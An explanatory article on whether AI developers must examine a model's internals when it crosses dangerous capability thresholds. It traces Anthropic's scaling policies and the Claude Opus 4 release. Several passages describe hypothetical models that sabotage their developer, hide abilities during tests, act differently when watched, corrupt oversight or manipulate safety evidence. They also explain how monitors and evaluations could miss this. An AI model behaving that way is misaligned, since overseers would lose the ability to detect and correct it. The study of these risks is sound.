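# Dangerous capability thresholds crossed without interpretability requirements

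## What a capability threshold is and what an interpretability requirement would be

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model, although it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections released with the model, mainly filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of its use, and tighter security against theft. None of the criteria for these protections required an explanation of how the model works internally.

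Anthropic could not have given a full account in any case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the general lack of understanding of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He explains that developers set the conditions of training but the mechanisms emerge by themselves, much as a gardener chooses the trellis but the plant grows on its own. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Whether a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability threshold should owe the public such an explanation depends on what the threshold is and what an explanation could consist of.

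### How a threshold policy works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and at which stronger safeguards are due. In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of basing a company policy on such thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, and nine of these policies contained capability thresholds.

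The developer starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe, and works out what capabilities a model would need to make that route possible. The most common routes are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most developers then write the threshold as a sentence, though xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores.

Developers can't directly test whether a model can help a novice build a weapon, since that would mean helping one do it, so they use stand-ins. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices in trials, how well it automated parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, because otherwise they could place a dangerous model below the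 threshold.

Someone has to judge how the results compare with the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure in Anthropic's policy of the time. A report on the model's capabilities went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision and, if they chose to proceed, informed the board first. The policy allowed release if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it was past the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Those safeguards cover both use of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers that constitute it, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters.

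Evidence from inside a model could in principle help show that the model lacks an ability or that a safeguard holds. But the process can go from test scores to a decision without such evidence, and no step requires anyone to explain why the model produced those scores.

### What it means to cross a threshold

Comparing test scores with a threshold written in words seldom gives a clear answer, so developers' announcements differ. Sometimes the developer judges that the model has reached the threshold. Sometimes it says only that it cannot rule this out, which reflects the limits of its tests as much as the model's capabilities. Anthropic said the latter when it announced Opus 4. It explained that its policy called for the higher safeguards when a model reached a threshold or when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Adopting safeguards for the second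 reason is a precautionary activation, and Anthropic kept the option of withdrawing them if further testing cleared the model.

A developer can also set a lower, early-warning threshold to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches the dangerous one. A model that reaches the lower threshold has come close to the dangerous one on at least some tests, but the developer is not claiming that the model has reached it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies still behind the leaders, lists "pre-hazard" and hazardous thresholds under separate headings.

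A count of threshold crossings needs to distinguish early warnings, confirmed crossings, and cases where a threshold was treated as reached mainly because the developer knew too little about the model to rule it out. Counting every early warning as a crossing exaggerates how many models developers have found dangerous, while a count of confirmed crossings alone omits the third group. There is reason to expect more cases of that kind, because Anthropic says that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to a threshold.

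### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the weights turn one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Evidence from activations or weights is internal evidence, while behavioural evidence comes from what the model writes or does. A developer can read every activation exactly, but it is hard to know what any of them means.

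The tool that needs the fewest resources for this purpose is a probe. A researcher collects texts with and without a given concept, records the model's activations for each, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the two groups. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, *w·a + b*, and classifies the concept as present when the result exceeds zero. Probes are fast enough to run while a model is in use. However, they detect only concepts that someone thought to label, and a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

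To find concepts nobody has labelled, one might hope to inspect neurons singly. Most of them turn out to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a list of activations *a* as a sum

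*a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

where the *d*'s are fixed directions from a very large dictionary and a penalty during training keeps nearly all the *f*'s at zero for any one text. Many of the resulting directions correspond to something a person can name, and researchers call them features. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things entirely.

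A circuit is a set of features linked so that some activate others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or it might work out the state first and then the capital. The researchers built a replacement model, in which features stand in for the original neurons, and mapped which features activated which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

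A map of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became Sacramento, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone.

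*ADAG* (2026) reports a similar result in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Steering a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" left Austin with a probability of 52.7% and Oklahoma with 22.1%. Steering certain other groups in the same circuit left Austin at 94% or more. The graph contained many such weak groups, which had labels about other states and hardly affected the answer.

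The explanation is therefore partial even for a question about Dallas. In Haiku, the two-step route exists alongside shortcut reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their replacement model reuses the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them, and whatever it cannot reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the analysis takes a person a few hours for a prompt of some tens of words. Amodei reports that researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found at most about 3%.

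A complete account would cover every mechanism that bears on a behaviour. A partial account can prove that a mechanism exists, as the Sacramento experiment does for the Texas step, but it cannot by itself prove that one is absent. Safety claims are often claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden aim or that no trick will get round its refusals. To prove such a claim, one must know what the unexplained remainder contains, or have good grounds for thinking that the tool would have found the aim or the weakness if it existed.

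### Four strengths of requirement

An interpretability requirement is a rule that makes training or release depend on internal evidence, or at the least on openness about it. Such a rule can be mild or severe. In order of increasing strength:

1. The developer must disclose what it examined inside the model. A frank statement that it examined nothing would comply.
2. The developer must carry out an examination. It could still release the model whatever turned up.
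3. The developer must use the findings in its affirmative case, that is, in a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptable. An awkward finding now needs an answer.
4. The model must pass a set standard before release. The rule fixes the standard beforehand, and a model that fails stays in the laboratory.

Amodei asks governments only for disclosure rules. He thinks interpretability methods are too immature to mandate, since "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He expects formal examinations of a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models, such as those at the safety level above the one it applied to Opus 4. That would come close to a set standard, but he does not commit to it.

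The affirmative case has a longer history in safety-critical industries, where engineers write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) follows an established formula in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers are increasingly expected to justify release in a similar way, and notes that some regulatory frameworks already require them to state their reasons. However, a safety case can rest entirely on filters and failed attempts to defeat them, without any evidence from inside the model.

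Not every call for "understanding" concerns a model's internals, either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks whether the people who approve a release understand enough about the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe enough. An executive could meet that demand by understanding the test results thoroughly, without knowing anything about the model's internal circuits.

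A set standard is by far the hardest of the four to write. The 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* acknowledges that no one yet has a reliable way to measure how well a developer understands its model. A developer could meet a careless standard with an explanation that is true but useless, such as one that declares every part of the model relevant to every behaviour. A more promising test would hide a known flaw in a model and require the developer's tools to find it at some minimum rate, which would at least give an examiner a result to assess.

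### Misuse and misalignment

How strong a requirement is reasonable depends on the danger. Misuse is harm done by people using a model, while misalignment leads to harm when the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend. Every policy in METR's survey addresses misuse in some form, but far fewer treat misalignment as a separate category. Those that do include Google DeepMind's, which has a separate set of levels for misalignment, and xAI's and Naver's, which list loss of control.

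*When can we trust model evaluations?* distinguishes capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. Behavioural tests can measure capabilities fairly well, even in a model that hides its ability, because testers can train the model on the task itself. For example, they might randomly split a set of questions about developing biological weapons, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To keep hiding what it knows, the model would have to resist the training process, which, according to the essay, is difficult until models are well beyond human ability. The check is weaker where testers can only reward successful attempts, because a model that never succeeds gives them nothing to reward.

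No comparable check exists for alignment. Training a model to do something does not show whether it would have done so unprompted, and a model that can tell it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. Amodei compares the behavioural approach to asking people whether they are terrorists. Evidence from inside the model might provide an independent check. To keep it independent, Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant about training models directly on the output of interpretability tools. If a model has been trained to pass an interpretability check, passing it is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

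Internal evidence has a smaller role in preventing misuse. Testers have to find a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) to know that one exists, and a hundred failed attempts do not prove that the next will fail. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and list the model's dangerous knowledge. That would be valuable, but filters, monitoring and access limits can do a good deal to prevent misuse even when developers cannot see inside the model. The absence of an interpretability requirement is therefore easier to defend at a weapons threshold like Anthropic's than it would be at a threshold for misalignment.

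The defence weakens as capabilities grow. *When can we trust model evaluations?* sketches a scheme in which capability tests are enough only while a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once it might be able to, the developer must also find out whether it would try, which according to the essay probably requires some understanding of the model. Crossing a capability threshold is some evidence that this point is approaching, even if the threshold was written with human misuse in mind. Thresholds for automated AI research are the most directly relevant, because a model with its own aims could use the same skill that a company would use to speed up its research.

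## What company policies and laws required

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, twenty months before the company released Claude Opus 4. It connected interpretability with the danger of misaligned models, but only in a guess about future models. When Anthropic later set thresholds for AI research, it asked for an argument about misalignment but did not specify a method. Interpretability returned in 2026 as a company plan. None of these provisions makes release depend on what researchers find inside a model.

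### The guess of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level required containment measures before the company trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Passing half of a set of test tasks, one of which was to write a worm that spread to poorly protected machines, would count as early signs.

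For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. It would release the model only if world-class experts, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject, failed to get seriously useful help from it. Classifiers would look for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic would keep records of inputs and outputs available for at least 30 days. Anthropic could have carried out all of these measures without examining the model's internals.

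Interpretability comes up one level higher, at ASL-4. Anthropic thought it too early to define ASL-4 with any confidence but offered a guess so that preparations could start. An ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, be able to replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world, or give a massive boost to a malicious AI project. The possible measures for such a model included "sufficient progress on the science of interpretability, alignment training, and model evaluations" to support an affirmative case that the company's models would not, of their own accord, try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

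Had this been a rule, it would have come close to requiring internal evidence in the affirmative case. But the wording loosely joins three fields of research, so a developer very confident in its behavioural tests could have argued that the case needed little from interpretability. Anthropic also warned that its ideas about the higher levels were "so speculative that they are likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". It conceded that nobody could generally give affirmative evidence of a model's safety at the time, and that showing mechanistically that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically was an unsolved research problem.

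Two firm promises in the same document could have turned the guess into a rule. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to define the next level in advance, but it worded this promise in two ways. In the general description, it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, while in the list of commitments it would define the ASL-4 *evaluations* before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Under the broader wording, Anthropic would have had to decide by the time of Claude Opus 4 whether an ASL-4 model needed interpretability evidence, but under the narrower one it only had to decide how it would recognise an ASL-4 model.

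### An affirmative case with no set method

The second major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, used "ASL" for sets of safeguards and specified which safeguards each capability threshold required. A model would cross a new threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems improve through scaling. Crossing it would require at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, an idea that had previously been speculative. It put off the details until a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

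This was an improvement in one respect, because the affirmative case was now tied to a threshold that Anthropic would test for. But the entry for the new threshold doesn't mention interpretability or any other method. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made its ASL-3 safeguards less prescriptive so that it could adapt them as its understanding improved. It may have left the method open here for the same reason.

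Anthropic was more specific about the weapons threshold. On the day the second version took effect, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 deployment safeguards with four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring after the event, and procedures for finding and patching jailbreaks. The slower monitoring might use a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to scan text cheaply and pass anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The monitors look for danger in what the model reads and writes, and no part of the design depends on knowing how the model arrived at its answer.

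### A safety case built from features

In November 2024 Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which does not commit the company to anything. The first sketch shows how an affirmative case might rest on interpretability. The document describes a developer whose tests cannot rule out either that its model could cause a catastrophe or that it could sabotage the developer. The model might, for example, plant subtle software vulnerabilities or write misleading summaries of experiments while working inside the company. It might also hide its abilities or motives until after release, or corrupt oversight that it takes part in, such as scoring safety tests for the developer. Behavioural tests alone provide little assurance that such a model is safe.

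In the sketch, the developer first trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. Its researchers list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that set off none of the sabotage tests labels the learned features so that the researchers can pick out those related to these concepts. They also prompt or steer the stronger model into misbehaving and note which features become active. Finally, they review the resulting features by hand and sort them into moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan.

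These features then serve as alarms while the model is in use. The user gets a notice when a feature of moderate concern activates, and the session ends when one of high concern does. Researchers then investigate if the developer has permission to read the transcript. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. This amounts to a set standard, though it applies after release.

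Checking for hidden abilities requires a separate experiment, in which the developer gives the model each test twice. One version opens by saying that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person, and the other by saying that this is a test before release. Researchers then strengthen features associated with treating a statement as true, so that the model acts as if the opening were correct. In the "unmonitored" version, a model that had been holding back during tests should score higher, and one that had been hiding bad motives should take opportunities to misbehave. In the sketch neither happens, and the developer counts this as evidence that the model does not behave differently when it is being tested.

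All of this depends on the features being the right ones, so the sketch includes a validation step. Researchers build three "model organisms", models deliberately trained to be malign in what they consider the most plausible ways. The features of concern must activate whenever these models misbehave and stay inactive in benign situations. They must also cause the harmful behaviour, so that switching them off prevents it. If the features change too much later in training, analysts instead repeat the whole search on each model organism without knowing how their colleagues trained it. In either case the developer must never use the features in training, which is a stricter form of Amodei's advice.

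This is a serious attempt to show that a model has no malign plan. The developer claims that its tools would have found such a plan, though not that it understands everything in the model, and it supports the claim with three planted examples, all of which were detected. Even if those examples were a random sample of the ways a model could be malign, detecting all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. They are not a random sample, because researchers can build only the kinds of malign model they have thought of.

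Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, has raised a more practical difficulty. Features of high concern must almost never activate in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. But automatic labelling relies on examples of a feature activating, so it is unclear how the developer would find such features. The sketch includes a partial answer, since prompting and steering can provoke activations that ordinary use does not. However, a model acting out a harmful plan on instruction might use different features from a model with a plan of its own.

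Anthropic judged that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage, and the experimental results in them are imaginary and optimistic. If adopted as a rule, the interpretability sketch would have required the affirmative case to include evidence from the model's internals, with a set standard for withdrawing the model. The sketch is still useful for judging later wording because it shows how much a developer would have to specify to give a phrase like "using interpretability" a definite meaning.

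### The rules in force when Claude Opus 4 appeared

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the two months before it released Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective 31 March, split the AI research threshold in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 when it can dramatically accelerate scaling. Version 2.1 also added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

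At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would now have to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The case would describe, "as relevant", evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, the mitigations in place and the overall reasoning. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic only expected to require such a case. Interpretability findings would count as evidence on alignment, but so would behavioural tests, and Anthropic could comply using either. This falls short of even disclosure, the mildest form of interpretability requirement.

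The omission is harder to defend here than at a weapons threshold, because Anthropic itself connected AI R&D-4 with misalignment. In May 2025, it explained why it would not extend its security rules to cover certain insiders. It said the threat at AI R&D-4 involves AI systems sabotaging the company from within on their own initiative, and generally doesn't involve anyone stealing the weights.

Version 2.1 also dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic said that keeping it would add needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. It still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached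 ASL-3. Under version 2.1, it could wait until a model was about to reach the higher threshold.

The new thresholds partly served the purpose of the old promise, because they specified which abilities evaluators should look for beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had never promised that its eventual definition of ASL-4 would include interpretability, but it no longer had a planned point at which to decide whether it would. The company expected to need ASL-4 safeguards at the CBRN-4 threshold and planned to add them "in a future update". When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had defined this threshold, which was above the one it was acting on, but had not published the safeguards for it.

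Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May and was in force at the release. Its ASL-3 deployment standard has seven criteria: threat modelling, layered defences, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and equivalent protection on partners' systems. The security standard has four more, and none of the eleven concerns the model's internal workings. Under the criterion on layered defences, Anthropic may add new technologies "when ready", which would allow but not require a filter that reads activations.

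One clause in version 2.2 came closer to requiring understanding. To show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skill, "explain why the tests yielded such results", and check that the results reflected the model's capabilities and not a fault in the test. A mechanistic explanation would satisfy this clause. Presumably, so would a careful reading of the transcripts to see where the model went wrong, and the clause set no standard for choosing between them. It also applied only when Anthropic argued that a model was below a threshold. If the company couldn't make that argument, it had to move to the higher safeguards but did not have to explain the ability it had failed to rule out.

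The duty to write an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 did not apply during 2025. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they described as practice for obligations the policy might impose later. They noted that the policy had so far applied mainly to misuse by people. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold either, although it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

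### Interpretability as a company plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, is a complete rewrite. The company had previously promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For each of four thresholds, it therefore listed its own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of other developers, alongside recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

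Mechanistic interpretability appears in one cell of this table, among the company's plans for the automation of research. Anthropic says there that it will perform systematic alignment assessments of how Claude tends to behave, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same wording.

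It is unclear what would fulfil this undertaking. Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", and the wording could mean either that researchers will use interpretability to examine Claude or that they will use it, like the red-teaming, to test whether their methods of examining Claude work. In *Three Sketches*, the developer had to say which features it would monitor, what would happen when they activated and how it would validate them. The plan includes none of these details, so a single experiment with a few features might fulfil it.

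Its force is also uncertain. The cell begins "We will", but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no separate plans. The details belong in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will publicly grade its own progress. It may change them, though it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. In the first progress report, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, neither of which concerned interpretability. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

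The threshold beside the plan is high. In version 3.0, a model would reach it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress had doubled for reasons that plausibly had much to do with automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would contain two years of normal progress, so effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace steady.

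The rule this replaced, in version 2.2, would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could do the job of one junior researcher. In version 3, the plan that mentions interpretability applies to a model that can do the job of the entire research staff. Version 3 also has an earlier misalignment threshold, for systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge to carry out disastrous sabotage. For that threshold, the company plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its published reports. Neither that plan nor the plans for the two weapons thresholds mention interpretability.

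Anthropic names no interpretability method at any threshold in its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and evidence that they lack a propensity to deceive might support this argument. Anthropic adds that developers should consider whether the models have manipulated the key evidence, since models at this stage may do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment.

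That warning gives a developer a reason to look for evidence that the model can't easily fake, and the obvious place to look is inside the model. But internal evidence doesn't avoid this problem if AI systems also do the interpretability work. *Three Sketches* listed automated interpretability as one of the procedures a model might undermine, so the developer it describes had a weaker model label the features.

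Anthropic has made some firmer promises tied to the recommendations. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field in models capable of automating research, it will delay development until it can make the recommended argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since the recommendations name no interpretability method, this promise does not by itself require one. Another promise could apply to interpretability. If a competitor adopts a measure that reduces risk much better than Anthropic's own and costs no more, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

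The strongest obligation in version 3 is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report with the results of its alignment evaluations and, as appropriate, any other evidence it considered. If it relied on interpretability findings, it should include them in the report. Anthropic must also disclose changes to the Roadmap and any goals it missed, including any on interpretability. But it could publish a Risk Report with no interpretability findings and still comply fully.

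An outside reviewer can recommend that Anthropic examine a model's internals, but the company's policy doesn't oblige it to follow the recommendation. Reviewers comment publicly on whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. Anthropic must arrange such a review when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that matters to judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request a review in other cases.

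### How the wordings compare

The table rates each text by what it requires Anthropic to do with evidence from inside a model. A general duty to argue that a model is safe does not count as an interpretability requirement if behavioural evidence alone could satisfy it.

| Text | Date | Threshold | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | ASL-3 | Security, red-teaming, misuse detection | None |
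| Policy 1.0 | September 2023 | ASL-4 | Progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluations to support an affirmative case | Close to use in an affirmative case, but only a guess |
| Policy 2.0 | October 2024 | AI research | Strong affirmative case expected on misaligned goals | None |
| *Three Sketches* | November 2024 | ASL-4 | Feature monitoring, steering and validation | Use in an affirmative case, with a standard for withdrawal, but not binding |
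| Policy 2.2 | May 2025 | CBRN-3, the weapons threshold for Opus 4 | Eleven criteria for deployment and security | None |
| Policies 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | AI R&D-4 | Affirmative case with evidence on alignment "as relevant" | None |
| Policies 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Automated research, company plan | Alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability | Examination, as a plan and not a firm commitment |
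| Policies 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Automated research, industry-wide | Strong argument that models lack dangerous goals | None |
| Policies 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | All, through Risk Reports | Results of alignment evaluations and other evidence considered | Disclosure, if the company used such evidence |

The two oldest wordings are the most demanding, but both come with disclaimers that make them non-binding. The only binding duty, disclosure, is the mildest. Overall, the wordings do not get steadily stronger or weaker over time.

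### Law and practice

All of these texts are voluntary. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate compliance documents, which cover laws such as California's SB 53, a statute with its own definitions of catastrophic risk. One therefore can't infer from the Responsible Scaling Policy what a statute requires, or what OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own policies require. Anthropic says it would like a law under which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. A regulator with that power could ask for internal evidence in a particular case even if the law never mentioned interpretability.

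A policy is also poor evidence of what a company does, and Anthropic has sometimes done less than its policy required and sometimes more. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But Bowman and colleagues wrote their report on sabotage before any rule required it, and when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write similar reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed AI R&D-4.

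Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess substance, so the review could establish that a Risk Report came out on time, but not whether the interpretability work behind it was any good.

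## Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3 protections in May 2025

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the predecessor of Opus 4, said there was "a substantial probability" that the company's next model would require ASL-3 safeguards.

The concern was mainly about biological weapons. Anthropic had given volunteers 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire one. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without safeguards. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one of them scored 91%. Average scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model, a ratio Anthropic calls uplift. The company had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Every plan still contained critical mistakes,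 and Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, its baseline protections.

After that release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory and expected to need practice in refining them. Because the company had planned the May activation before the final results came in, the activation is weaker evidence about Opus 4's abilities than it might seem.

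### The biological tests

Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4 from different points in training, including versions without safety training. One team compiled the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test, and a second team criticised its report. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, in which a low score can show that a model is below a threshold. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold, are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

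Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, describes a new uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a weapons acquisition plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, averaged 25%. The table lists the trial's results alongside those of the other ASL-3 tests.

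| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, adds significant risk | 63%, an uplift of 2.53 | 42%, an uplift of 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above | Above |
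| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level on three |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to matter |

Opus 4's uplift was below the threshold of 2.8, so taken literally, the risk was acceptable. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3, which seems right for such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86. The ratio also could not have confirmed that ASL-3 was needed, because with a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

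The virology tasks, in which the model works alone through the steps of a complex process, were more worrying. Scores reflect the best of five attempts. On the first task, Opus 4 exceeded Anthropic's threshold for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic said this increased its concern but did not treat one test as decisive. All participants in the uplift trial had again made critical mistakes.

Several of the other tests no longer gave Anthropic much information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis prompted by the Opus 4 decision, found that AI systems had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind. A model that passes such a test might be dangerous or might only be good at answering questions. On the weapons knowledge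 questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable, and it reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in one system card and 18 in the next.

The decision to release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 also required judgement. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Participants in the uplift trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its conclusion. It relied on the overall pattern, in which Sonnet 4 was modestly better than its predecessor and clearly behind Opus 4.

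The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but these results concern only one. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

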